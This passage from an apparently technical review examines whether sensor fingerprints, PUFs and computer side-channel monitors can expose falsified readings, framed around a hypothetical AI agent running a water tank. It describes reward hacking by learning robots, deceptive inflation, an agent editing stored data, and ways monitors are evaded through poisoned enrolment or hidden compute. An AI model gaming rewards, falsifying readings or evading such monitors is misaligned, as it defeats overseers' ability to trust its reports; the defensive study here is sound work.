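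Switching to a new receiver seems to reduce accuracy more than the passage of a week does. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 65 to 70 per cent accuracy on later days with receivers absent from training. With five receivers in the training data, the average rose to 78.7 per cent. *Hamiltonian-Inspired Attention Mechanism for Scalable RF Transmitter Fingerprinting* (2026) used the same 12 receivers for training and testing. After training on three days of data, its networks recognised six transmitters 88 to 94 per cent of the time about a week later. The tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

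A verifier can also adapt its classifier using a few recordings from the new receiver. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy of 81.53 per cent on the same day and 81.25 per cent on another day when half of those recordings were labelled. With fewer labels, accuracy was 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points lower on another day than on the same day. Labelling a recording requires knowing for certain which device sent the signal.

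Placement also affects forgery detectors. Guo and colleagues trained detectors on forged satellite signals from one or two positions in an office. The detectors were almost perfect in those positions, but in some others they rated forgeries as more genuine than real satellite signals, even though the forger's radio was the same throughout. Adding a third position to the training data largely solved the problem.

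### Wrong bits in PUFs

Three studies counted the wrong bits in PUF responses before and after a change in conditions. Zeinzinger and colleagues compared the SRAM of two closely related microcontrollers. In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) read the start-up patterns of 16 small circuit boards about ten times a minute for two years. In *ioPUF+*, Porlapothula, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) used the exact values of the resistors built into a chip's connection pins instead of SRAM.

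| PUF | Devices | Wrong bits under enrolment conditions | Wrong bits after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM of an entry-level chip (Zeinzinger and colleagues) | 14 | 3.9% | 5.3% at 10 °C, 5.4% at 50 °C |
| SRAM of a faster chip from the same family (same study) | 14 | 4.2% | 6.8% at 10 °C, 7.7% at 50 °C |
| SRAM at room temperature (Wang and colleagues) | 16 | 2.5% | 3.0% after two years |
| Pin resistors (Porlapothula and colleagues) | 32 | 0% | At worst 2.6% with temperature, 2.1% with supply voltage |

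The two related microcontrollers differed more than Zeinzinger and colleagues expected, and in the worst reading from the faster model, 11.4 per cent of bits were wrong. A designer therefore has to test each model rather than rely on results from a similar one. Errors also depended on how far the temperature was from its value at enrolment, so a chip enrolled in a warm factory may produce more errors in a cold tank.

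Even these modest error rates can make a key unrecoverable. Zeinzinger and colleagues derived a key from a 128-bit pattern recorded at 25 °C, using a method that could correct five wrong bits. It worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 and 50 °C. A version that could correct eight bits worked at all three temperatures, but it needed 1,600 kibibytes of helper data, about three times the permanent memory of either chip. More conventional error correction needs far less space. Correcting eight bits may still not be enough for the faster chip, which averaged about ten wrong bits in 128 at 50 °C.

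Ordinary use as memory ages an SRAM PUF. When a cell stores the value it usually starts up with, the transistor that favours that value wears out, so the cell becomes more balanced and its next start-up less predictable. An earlier test, which used high temperature and voltage to speed up ageing, suggested that errors would rise from 5.3 to 7.2 per cent in two years. Wang and colleagues found a smaller increase, which is better evidence about normal use. But they tested a different chip at room temperature, and they worked for Intrinsic-ID, which sells SRAM PUFs.

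Circuits that measure delay can age very differently on the same chip. In Cetin and colleagues' test, 535 hours of accelerated ageing slowed a ring oscillator by 2.6 per cent but reduced the output of a delay sensor by 44 per cent. More than three-quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours, so a device enrolled when new will change fastest soon after enrolment. These circuits detect tampering and are not physically unclonable functions (PUFs). Ageing would have little effect on a PUF that compares two ring oscillators if it slowed both equally.

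Designers can reduce PUF errors by leaving out unstable bits at enrolment. *DUFT* (2026) describes choosing SRAM bits at the highest temperature in the test range, because more of them are unstable when hot. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that, with another selection method, 1 per cent of bits changed at 25 °C, 1.33 per cent at 40 to 80 °C and 1.67 per cent after five hours of ageing. Future ageing is harder to allow for. *ASCH-PUF* (2023) reports that, in a test with 96 hours of accelerated ageing on two chips, one selection method had to flag more bits to catch those that would fail later, which made it less accurate.

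Other designs compensate inside the circuit. *Silicon Physical Unclonable Function resistant to a 10²⁵-trial brute force attack* describes a chip that monitors its own temperature and manufacturing variation, and keeps errors below 0.1 per cent at 125 °C or with a 10 per cent change in supply voltage. The review *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) includes a ring-oscillator PUF that degrades 37 per cent less with age than conventional ones on programmable chips. Both designs require a suitable chip from the start, so they cannot help a sensor already installed in the tank.

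### Sensor noise after six months

The evidence for sensor noise is much thinner. *NoiSense* reports 90 per cent accuracy for three industrial level sensors on data collected over six months, and the researchers conclude that the fingerprints are stable. But they give one figure for the whole period, which could hide a gradual decline. They also recorded cheap ultrasonic sensors for three hours, removed them, put them back and recorded for two more hours. The paper illustrates the result with the frequency patterns of two sensors, which still looked distinct.

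The researchers acknowledge that sensors wear out and that a river or dam is harsher than a testbed. They expect wear to affect each sensor differently, so each should still have a unique fingerprint, though a new one, after retraining. This is plausible but untested. They also assume that background noise affects all sensors alike and can be cancelled out, which seems less likely for sensors in different places.

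*Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* relies on simulations and leaves long-term reliability to future laboratory work. The paper recommends noise fingerprints only as a supplement to digital certificates.

### What a looser threshold costs

The simplest response to drift is to tolerate more of it. Suppose a PUF in the tank's sensor gives a 128-bit response, and the verifier accepts it if at most 32 bits differ from the enrolled ones. If each bit is wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of acceptance is

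P(accept) = Σ C(128, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 32,

where C(128, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 128.

For a forger who guesses at random, *p* is 0.5, and the false acceptance rate is about one in 156 million. For the genuine chip, *p* is its bit error rate. If that rate is 5 per cent, six or seven bits are wrong on average, and the verifier rejects the chip about once in 220 trillion checks. At 20 per cent, about 26 bits are wrong on average, and the false rejection rate rises to 6.7 per cent. A 20 per cent bit error rate is high but realistic for some designs, since Chatterjee and colleagues' PUF reached about that level.

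The next table shows what happens if the owner loosens the threshold to accept a chip with 20 per cent errors. It includes a second forger, whose model of the PUF correctly predicts 70 per cent of the bits.

| Bits allowed to differ | Guessing forger accepted | Forger with 70% model accepted | Genuine chip rejected | False alarms a day, at one check a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 156 million | 13% | 6.7% | 96 |
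| 36 | 1 in 2.5 million | 36% | 1.0% | 15 |
| 40 | 1 in 75,000 | 66% | 0.09% | 1 |
| 48 | 1 in 340 | 97% | 0.0001% | Almost none |

Allowing 40 wrong bits almost eliminates false alarms and still stops nearly every random guess. But it also lets a forger with a mediocre model succeed two times in three, up from one in eight at the stricter threshold.

Real bit errors may not be independent, because heat can disturb many bits at once. *DUFT* reports that error correction based on an average error rate per bit would have corrected far too few errors, so its designers used the measured spread of errors instead. If errors cluster in the tank's chip too, the genuine sensor will fail more often than the table shows.

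### Updating the record

The owner can enrol the sensor again instead of loosening the threshold. *NoiSense* recommends retraining after every maintenance cycle, and *Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* suggests that each sensor's reference may need to be renewed periodically.

The sensor's data must be trustworthy at each new enrolment, because the verifier uses what it records then as its standard for genuine data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, found that an attacker who could alter only part of a radio classifier's training data succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time in most tests. The agent may have been running the tank for months before a second enrolment, so the owner would first have to make sure that the sensor and its data were still genuine.

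A verifier can avoid formal re-enrolment by adjusting its threshold to recent data, as Abdul Razak and colleagues did with genuine traffic from ships. This works only if the recent data is genuine.

Another approach looks for sudden changes. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) applies it to water-plant data, using a program that gives each period a score *s*ₜ for how unusual the readings are. The alarm depends only on how much the score has risen since the previous period:

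*c*ₜ = max(0, *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁).

The paper sets the limit for *c*ₜ from a period of normal operation, at a level expected to give a false alarm about every three hours with one score every ten seconds. It acknowledges that this measure is less sensitive to slow shifts. *c*ₜ is large if the score doubles in one step, but may stay below the limit throughout if the score doubles over a day. This is useful when the cause is a warming sensor, but the formula cannot distinguish sensor drift from gradual falsification.

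The closest published evidence comes from biometrics, where systems update their record of a person's face or typing. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, describe two opposite errors. If the system adds an impostor's samples to the record, the record moves away from the real person and the system accepts more impostors. If it rejects too many genuine samples, the record falls behind the person's real changes. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) showed that an attacker can exploit such updates to impersonate a user. It also proposes a way to detect the attack, tested on a large set of face images. A verifier that learns from the sensor data it has accepted has to balance the same two errors, although sensor noise is very different from faces and typing.

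Cetin and colleagues recommend recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed bounds, so that an adversary cannot gradually shift the accepted range. They have not tested this against an attacker. The bounds would have to allow for normal ageing, which changed one sensor's output by 44 per cent in their experiment.

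## What does a genuine sensor prove if the scene is staged?

A sensor that passes every fingerprint check is the right device and responded to something physical, but that may not be what the owner wanted to measure. Somebody can stage the scene by changing what is in front of the sensor, which then measures the changed thing correctly. Another method is a transduction attack, in which somebody aims sound, light or radio waves at the sensor and its hardware turns them into a false reading.

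*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2020 survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a hairdryer. Pointing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor makes it read higher than the rest of the room, but the reading is still the true temperature beside the sensor. Radio interference in the wiring can produce the same reading when nothing near the sensor is hot. The survey covers only the interference and leaves out the hairdryer, along with fake fingers on fingerprint readers, because a better sensor wouldn't solve those problems.

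Sensor spoofing and a staged scene can look alike from outside. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, by Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues, retells a news report about Chinese students who had to walk at least 10,000 steps a day. Some bought devices that added 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour to their phones' step counts. The paper classes this as sensor spoofing. But if such a device just rocks the phone, the sensor is correctly measuring real motion, and the scene is staged.

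### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known scene staged by an AI agent comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A program inferred a reward from their choices, and the agent learned to earn it. In one simulated task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

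The video accurately showed the simulated scene. OpenAI solved the problem for that task by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but somebody had to notice the trick first.

The robot didn't need to understand that it was misleading anyone, because training rewarded whatever the judges approved of. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) develops a theory of this problem, using software examples. In one, an agent installs programs on a computer, and the person rating it sees only a log. If the person thinks the agent is unlikely to hide error messages, training can favour hiding them. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, meaning the person systematically overestimates how well the agent has done.

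AI models now do much of this judging, and they have the same blind spot. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed by up to three cameras. One test showed the models the same attempt with and without the view needed to judge it. None of them signalled that this view was missing, although the best ranked whole attempts well enough to select the better ones. The test doesn't measure how often a robot would learn to exploit this weakness.

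Extra cameras make it easier to tell whether a robot has done its task. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports tests on three real tasks, such as folding a T-shirt, with 60 attempts at each. A model judged whether the robot had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. It was right 83.9 per cent of the time with one view and 92.8 per cent with several, so the extra views removed more than half of its errors. However, the failures seem to have been ordinary ones, and a robot that had learned to hide its failures would be a harder test.

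### The wrong drawer

In the nearest recent case with learning robots, the error came from the reward model rather than a blocked view. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. Robometer often gave high scores when the robot opened the upper drawer.

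The researchers then ran the trained control programs on a real arm. The table gives the results of 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True result from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score on corrected video | 18.3% | 10.8% |

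Training on Robometer's score nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures, but successes also rose, so someone who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Robometer's overall accuracy was also misleading. In simulation, it separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.850, but successes from wrong-drawer failures with only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall score was high because the robot achieved little in most failures, which made them easy to recognise.

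Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes increased. If π₀(*x*) is the chance of an outcome *x* before training and *r*(*x*) its reward, the ideal result of this kind of training is

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where β sets how strongly training discourages change. Suppose the robot starts with 17 per cent successes, 14 per cent wrong drawers and 69 per cent other failures. If the first two outcomes earn 0.6, the last earns 0.2 and β is 0.4, the shares become 30, 25 and 45 per cent. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one. It only has to score higher than the outcomes it replaces.

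The researchers used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would produce the same problem in a stacking task. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. Their remedy, the corrected video in the table, redraws each scene with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting place, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing.

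Nobody arranged the drawers to mislead the camera, so the scene wasn't staged in the full sense. But the consequence for fingerprints is the same, because the score was wrong even though the camera was genuine and the pictures were accurate.

The water tank's sensor receives much the same echo from any surface one metre below it as from water at that distance. An agent that controls only a valve and a pump can hardly put such a surface there, but a robot that services the tank could.

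### A photograph of a screen

A camera that signs its photographs will sign a photograph of a screen. The camera is working correctly, unlike the Nikon camera that signed another camera's picture, because it recorded light that reached its own sensor. The photograph also carries the camera's genuine noise fingerprint, because each pixel responds in its usual way whether the light comes from water or from a picture of water.

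Depth data can expose the simplest kind of staging, in which the camera photographs a screen. The points on a screen all lie on one plane, while a real view into the tank includes a near rim and water farther away. Sony records depth information with the pictures from some of its signing cameras for this reason. The check resembles OpenAI's white lines, since both provide information about depth that an ordinary picture lacks.

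Depth data shows only that the scene had the right shape. A solid model of the tank would have that shape too, and a painting or a document photographed genuinely would look as flat in the depth data as a screen. Some depth sensors measure distance by sending out light and timing its return, so light from another source can cause false readings. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which lasers created false points in the data of a lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars.

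### Signals that act on the hardware

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey than Yan and colleagues' paper of the same short title, gives the most recent classification of transduction attacks. It divides them by the signal that reaches the sensor. An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor is meant to measure, but it is too strong or at the wrong frequency. A cross-field signal is a different physical kind.

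| Type | Example | Longest distance shown |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range, frequency | Ultrasound that a microphone records as audible speech | About 20 metres |
| Out of range, strength | Laser light that drives an optical sensor to its maximum | More than 10 metres |
| Cross-field, light | Laser light that a microphone records as sound | 25 metres |
| Cross-field, sound | Sound that shakes the moving parts of a motion sensor | 7.7 metres |
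| Cross-field, radio | Radio waves that a sensor's wires pick up like an aerial | Generally short |

In most of these studies, the attacker couldn't touch the target but had studied an identical sensor or its documentation. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack, so the distances may overstate the danger outside a laboratory. They found no attack that used heat, which is hard to send far or change quickly.

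One mechanism explains how a very fast signal can pass for a slow measurement. If a converter takes *f*ₛ samples a second, a signal of frequency *f* above half that rate appears at

*f*ₐ = |*f* − *k f*ₛ|,

where *k* is *f*/*f*ₛ rounded to the nearest whole number. With 1,000 samples a second, interference at 1,001 hertz looks like a wave of 1 hertz, because each sample catches it slightly later in its cycle. A verifier that has only the samples cannot tell the two apart. A filter in front of the converter should remove the interference first, but real filters let some of a strong signal through.

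For the tank, the most obvious transduction attack is a false echo at the frequency the sensor expects. Yan and colleagues' definition covers this attack because it includes malicious signals of any kind, but Xiao and colleagues' classification doesn't, because the signal lies within the sensor's normal range. That is also why better filters wouldn't stop it.

### Falling silent at random

PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues proposed in 2015, tries to catch false echoes. It works with active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. The sensor stops transmitting for short, random periods. Ignoring the travel time of the echo, the received signal is

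*y*(*t*) = *u*(*t*)*e*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *n*(*t*),

where *e* is the true echo, *a* the attacker's signal and *n* the noise, and *u* is 1 while the sensor transmits and 0 while it is silent. During a silence the true echo disappears, so any energy above the noise must come from somewhere else.

A year later, in *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter, which uses light to count the drops of an infusion, and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. They object more generally that an active sensor sends its challenge to the attacker as well as to the object, so the attacker can notice when the sensor's signal stops and stop too.

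No attacker can stop the false signal instantly, but the verifier measures only at intervals. If it samples every millisecond and the attacker reacts within a tenth of a millisecond, the false signal may be gone before the next sample. According to *Lightbox* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023), PyCRA still works only if the sensor samples at an impractically high rate.

The tank's sensor could skip pulses at random, which would expose a device that sends false echoes on a fixed schedule. This would be less effective against a device that detects each pulse before responding, because the true echo takes several milliseconds to return and electronics can react much faster than that. Skipping pulses can't expose an object placed in front of the sensor, because the object only reflects pulses and so produces no echo when one is skipped.

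Kim and colleagues' own defence uses a physical fingerprint of the light a sensor emits. Light-emitting diodes of the same model differ slightly in colour because manufacturing varies. *Lightbox* learns the spectrum of the sensor's own light source and rejects light that doesn't match. It needs no examples of the attacker's light, whereas many systems can only choose from a list of known devices.

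The attackers in the tests had no access to the sensor but knew its model. *Lightbox* was more than 99 per cent accurate against attackers who overloaded the sensor, used another light source of the same model, or combined a small number of sources to imitate the genuine spectrum. This is better evidence than most noise fingerprints have, because the last of these attacks was designed with the defence in mind. Kim and colleagues did not consider attacks that use a different kind of signal, such as radio waves in the wiring.

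The tank's sensor would need an acoustic equivalent. Cheek and colleagues' five ultrasonic sensors did have distinguishable pulses, but nobody tried to forge them.

### Asking another sensor

Two sensors that work on different principles are hard to fool with one signal. Tharayil and colleagues tested this on phones, where the gyroscope measures rotation and the magnetometer measures the surrounding magnetic field. Sound can disturb the first and magnets the second. When a phone turns in a steady field **B** with angular velocity **ω**, the field it measures should change at the rate

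d**B**/d*t* = −**ω** × **B**.

If the phone turns at one radian a second about an axis at right angles to a field of 30 microtesla, the measured field should change at 30 microtesla a second. If the measured rate is very different, at least one sensor is wrong.

This comparison was 97 to 99 per cent accurate on two Android phones and 95.7 per cent on a small connected sensor board, but only 74.4 per cent on an iPhone. Its accuracy evidently depends on sensor quality, since noise from both sensors affects the comparison. Tharayil and colleagues also built a detector that examines a single sensor, which did about as well against crude interference. They concede that it can't catch an attacker who replays earlier readings, because those readings are normal in every respect. Comparing two sensors can catch a replay as long as the attacker doesn't control both.

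Xiao and colleagues warn that programs that combine sensors don't always give them equal weight. In one study of self-driving cars, satellite positioning dominated the result whenever the other sensors were uncertain, so false satellite signals could control the estimate. They also warn that interference traveling along a shared power cable can reach every sensor at once.

At the tank, a pressure sensor on the floor would provide a useful comparison. If ρ is the density of water, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the level, the water adds a pressure of

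*p* = ρ*gh*,

which is about 9.8 kilopascals for one metre. Suppose an object makes the ultrasonic sensor report one metre when the level is only 0.60. The pressure sensor would show about 5.9 kilopascals, and the owner would know that something was wrong. The same comparison would catch a false echo. It would not catch an agent that edits both readings in the database, and somebody with enough access to the tank could stage a false situation for both sensors.

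### Keeping the signal out

Shielding blocks foreign sound, light or radio waves before they reach the sensor. Xiao and colleagues note that it adds size and cost and can interfere with normal measurement. Some sensors cannot be fully shielded. Kim and colleagues point out that a smoke detector that uses a beam of light has to let smoke into the beam, and a cover that kept out all foreign light would also keep out the smoke.

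The tank is an easier case, because the sensor only needs to reach the water. A closed metal tank would keep out much of the sound and radio noise from outside and make it harder to put an object under the sensor. But the lid has to open for maintenance, and the sensor's power cable passes through it. The owner would also have to know whether anyone had opened the tank, which is the kind of thing the radio-monitored room is meant to detect.

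### Why a better fingerprint cannot expose a staged scene

If a staged scene sends the transducer exactly the signal that an honest scene would send, the readings have the same statistics, because the sensor, its noise and its electronics are the same in both cases. Any check that uses only those readings, however good its classifier, must therefore accept both equally often. For example, a verifier that wrongly rejects one per cent of honest readings will accept 99 per cent of the staged ones.

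Real staging is seldom that exact. A rigid surface doesn't ripple like water, for example, so a verifier might notice that the readings are too steady. But that would be evidence of an unusual scene, and the fingerprint would still be correct.

A fingerprint may detect a transduction attack because the attack adds something to the sensor's normal signal. *NoiSense* detected a false echo by the change in the noise, and *Lightbox* detected foreign light by its spectrum. Neither result covers every attack of this type. If interference raised all the readings by 40 centimetres and left their scatter unchanged, a check that first subtracts the average level would miss it.

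An RF fingerprint or an ordinary physical unclonable function (PUF) can't reveal either kind of falsehood, because neither the fingerprint nor the PUF depends on the water level. Even Rührmair's temperature-sensitive PUF, which is itself the sensor, would correctly prove the temperature of the hot air if someone pointed a hairdryer at it. The radio-monitored room is harder to stage, because its responses depend on the arrangement of everything in it.

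## Have these methods been tested on AI systems, and which attackers were left out?

There seems to be no published test in which a learning AI agent tries to get false readings past a physical fingerprint check. The closest experiments monitor computers that run AI, or protect the pictures a camera sends to an image classifier. Their adversary is a hacker, a dishonest owner or a tampered sensor, and it rarely adapts to the defence.

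### Listening to an agent's computer

A computer gives off weak radio waves as the currents in its processor and memory change. In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these waves to check what a language-model agent was doing. They wanted the check to work even if a hacker had full control of the operating system. Such a hacker can forge every log on the computer but has no access to a radio receiver next to it.

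The agent acts by running skills, such as querying a database or compressing log files. Each skill takes several seconds and uses the processor, memory, disk and network in a different mix. Two receivers about two centimetres from a laptop recorded its emissions. A program cut each recording into half-second windows, computed 320 statistics per window, and classified each window as background, normal work or attack. It then combined the results into one verdict for the whole recording.

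The main collection has 12,232 records, covering 16 benign skills and 22 attack skills. On a test set of 11,800 records, the detector reached an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.9945, meaning it almost always scored an attack record above a benign one. At the chosen threshold, it caught all 1,650 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.16 per cent of the 10,150 benign records. Attacks made up 14 per cent of the test set, but they are rarer in practice. If only one record in 10,000 were an attack, the operator would have to investigate about 116 false alarms for every real one.

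The high score also depends partly on a measurement artefact. The detector relied heavily on the signal from a receiver tuned to 1.8 gigahertz, where the researchers expected to pick up the processor's activity. When they later surveyed frequencies up to 3 gigahertz, they found that this signal came partly from the computer adjusting its processor's clock speed. Software controls that adjustment, so a hacker who has taken over the computer may control it too.

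Gan and colleagues then made new recordings at 80 and 800 megahertz, which they consider more defensible. On these, the detector caught 90.3 per cent of attack records but recognised only 70 per cent of background records, mistaking most of the rest for attacks. These results are probably the better guide to real performance, although they cover only 14 of the attack skills. In another of their tests, on a smaller collection at the original frequencies, the detector caught 83 to 86 per cent of attacks.

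Temperature and other slow changes were a serious problem. On one set of recordings, the statistics carried about 18 times as much information about a record's collection cycle as about the skill the agent was using. Even after the researchers corrected for temperature, a classifier tested on cycles absent from the training data scored only 0.146, where 1 is perfect, when choosing among 16 benign skills. With three skills, it scored 0.894.

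Checking a whole workflow means comparing the sequence of skills the agent used with the intended sequence, which is hard if the detector cannot identify the skills. Gan and colleagues designed such a comparison but did not test it on a large scale. Their experiments also used the computer's own event records to find the active part of each recording. A deployed system would have to rely on a trusted schedule instead.

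The adversary was a hijacker who adds, drops or replaces skills, not the agent itself. To catch the hijacker, the system compares the computer's activity with a trusted record of the workflow that the agent's planner intended. If the agent at the water tank planned to edit the stored levels, the edit might be part of the intended workflow and raise no alarm.

### When the owner is the adversary

Research on verifying AI agreements treats the hardware's owner as the party likely to cheat. If governments agreed to limit the training of AI models, inspectors would need to know whether a chip was training a model or only running one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one AI chip. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary model use and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy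 on models it had not been trained on.

They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector that had seen only the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under most disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the hardest. They raised that to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule written with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle a new disguise.

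Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a method closer to fingerprint enrolment. The verifier records only the work the owner has declared, and later flags anything that looks different. In recordings from a separate day, this check detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, detectors that looked only for unusual activity did little better than chance. An agent's ordinary work is probably too varied for that approach, whereas Kimpson's chip ran a single small model.

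The weak point was enrolment, which set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second windows of declared work. After Kimpson added 18 windows of training to them, the monitor missed every window of the hardest hidden run. False alarms did not increase, and the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so neither measure revealed the problem. This result supports the concern about re-enrolling the tank's sensor after the agent has been running the tank for months.

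Even a perfect meter leaves the owner some room to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations a second, *r* the energy each one takes and *P*₀ the overhead. The meter measures only *P*. If the overhead is 100 watts and the meter reads 300, the chip could be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each, or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule. Using measurements from real chips, the researchers calculated that in the worst case an owner could hide 1.16 times as much work as the machine's entire declared capacity. With the strictest additional checks the figure fell to 0.059. The worst case is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41. As with a staged scene, the reading is genuine, and the adversary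 controls what lies behind it.

In these studies the owner could not touch the probe. Kimpson also did not test an owner who adjusts the disguise after learning how the detector responds.

### Sensors that feed an AI

*ClawGuard* and the power probes check a computer's activity. *Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor* (2024) deals with the input to an AI system. Earlier work had shown that someone with access to the cable between a camera and a computer could alter the images sent through it. In one case, a classifier that an attacker had tampered with beforehand misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

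The defence derives a secret key from a physical unclonable function (PUF) inside the image sensor. The voltage offset of a transistor in each pixel varies slightly from pixel to pixel, and comparing two neighbouring pixels gives a 1 or a 0. The system turns 704 of these bits into a key and uses it to compute a code for each picture. The receiving computer has the same key and checks the code in an isolated part of its processor. The sensor subtracts the offsets from ordinary pictures, so a forger who collects those pictures should learn less about the offsets than about a camera's noise fingerprint.

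In the demonstration, an untouched picture passed the check, while pictures with small or large alterations failed. The sensor also reproduced its response reliably, although it was tested in only one environment. In 132,000 readings of 32-bit blocks, no block had more than four wrong bits, and the system could correct up to seven.

The researchers altered the pictures inside their own control chip, after it had computed the code, instead of attacking the cable. They did not run an AI classifier. Of the three threats they describe, they left the two that involve malicious software for future work. The demonstration is best read as evidence that the parts work together. The method also protects the picture only on its way to the computer, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that "authenticated provenance does not guarantee physical correctness".

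*Noise-Driven AI Sensors* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for medicine. A PUF supplies keys for the sensors, and the AI again only receives their data, which it checks for irregular heartbeats.

The experiment most like the water tank is in *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection*, which connects a real controller to a simulated tank and a simulated PUF. In 5.18 hours of normal operation, the system wrongly flagged 72 of 286,281 readings, or about 14 an hour. The researchers then imitated a dishonest supplier who had hidden a circuit in the level sensor to make it report too low a level. The system raised an alarm all three times the circuit became active.

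However, the alarms came from a separate check on the spread of recent readings, which detected the sudden jump, and not from the PUF. The PUF seems to take its input from the level already stored in the controller, so a false level of 100 would produce the response enrolled for 100. The test included only abrupt changes, so it gives no evidence about a sensor that goes wrong gradually.

### Guards as well as fingerprints

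A design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives PUFs a much smaller role. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival states might check each other's AI computation. Devices on the network cables record short cryptographic summaries of the data passing through. The owner keeps the full data and must later submit random samples of it to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results.

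This design can use PUFs, seals and hardware signing keys, but it must not rely on any of them as the only defence against counterfeits and tampering. Cameras, sensors or guards also watch the equipment. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary whose abilities are unknown. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

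The design also considers more kinds of adversary than most fingerprint tests do, including a dishonest owner, a compromised supply chain and a verifier who wants to steal the owner's secrets. But it is a working draft that invites criticism, and it reports no test of the complete system.

### Which attackers researchers have tried

The next table shows which attackers published tests have covered. "Broken" means an attack succeeded against at least one design, "tested" means researchers tried an attack and the system mostly detected it, and "untested" means there seems to be no published experiment. The last column covers monitoring a computer's power use or radio emissions.

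| Attacker | Sensor noise | RF fingerprint | PUF | Computer monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a radio or other transmitter | Tested | Broken | Broken | Untested |
| Holder of past data | Broken for cameras, untested for level sensors | Broken | Broken | Untested |
| Owner of the device | Untested | Untested | Broken | Tested, but broken by a corrupted enrolment |
| Software on the host computer | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested |
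| Supplier | Untested | Broken through the recognition software | Tested in simulation, where another check raised the alarm | Untested |
| Insider at the verifier | Untested | Broken through the training data | Untested | Untested |
| Learning agent with feedback and machinery near the sensor | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

One broken design doesn't show that the whole method fails, because many of the successful attacks were on radio classifiers that could not reject unknown devices or on PUFs that reveal their responses. Designs that haven't been tested may still be vulnerable, like the PUFs on Fei and colleagues' list that seemed resistant to machine learning until someone broke them.

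The insider row is based on little evidence. Its one "broken" entry comes from experiments in which an attacker altered part of a radio classifier's training data, as an insider could. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when someone on the verifier's side leaks a secret list of challenges or loosens a threshold.

The tests also mostly cover one type of attacker at a time, but the agent at the tank could combine the abilities of several. It already has the past readings and runs software on the host. If the verifier's program uses the same computers, the agent may also have an insider's access.

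### An agent that learns from each attempt

A direct test would need an agent that gains from a false reading, gets repeated feedback and controls machinery near a real, fingerprinted sensor. Researchers have studied parts of this setup separately.

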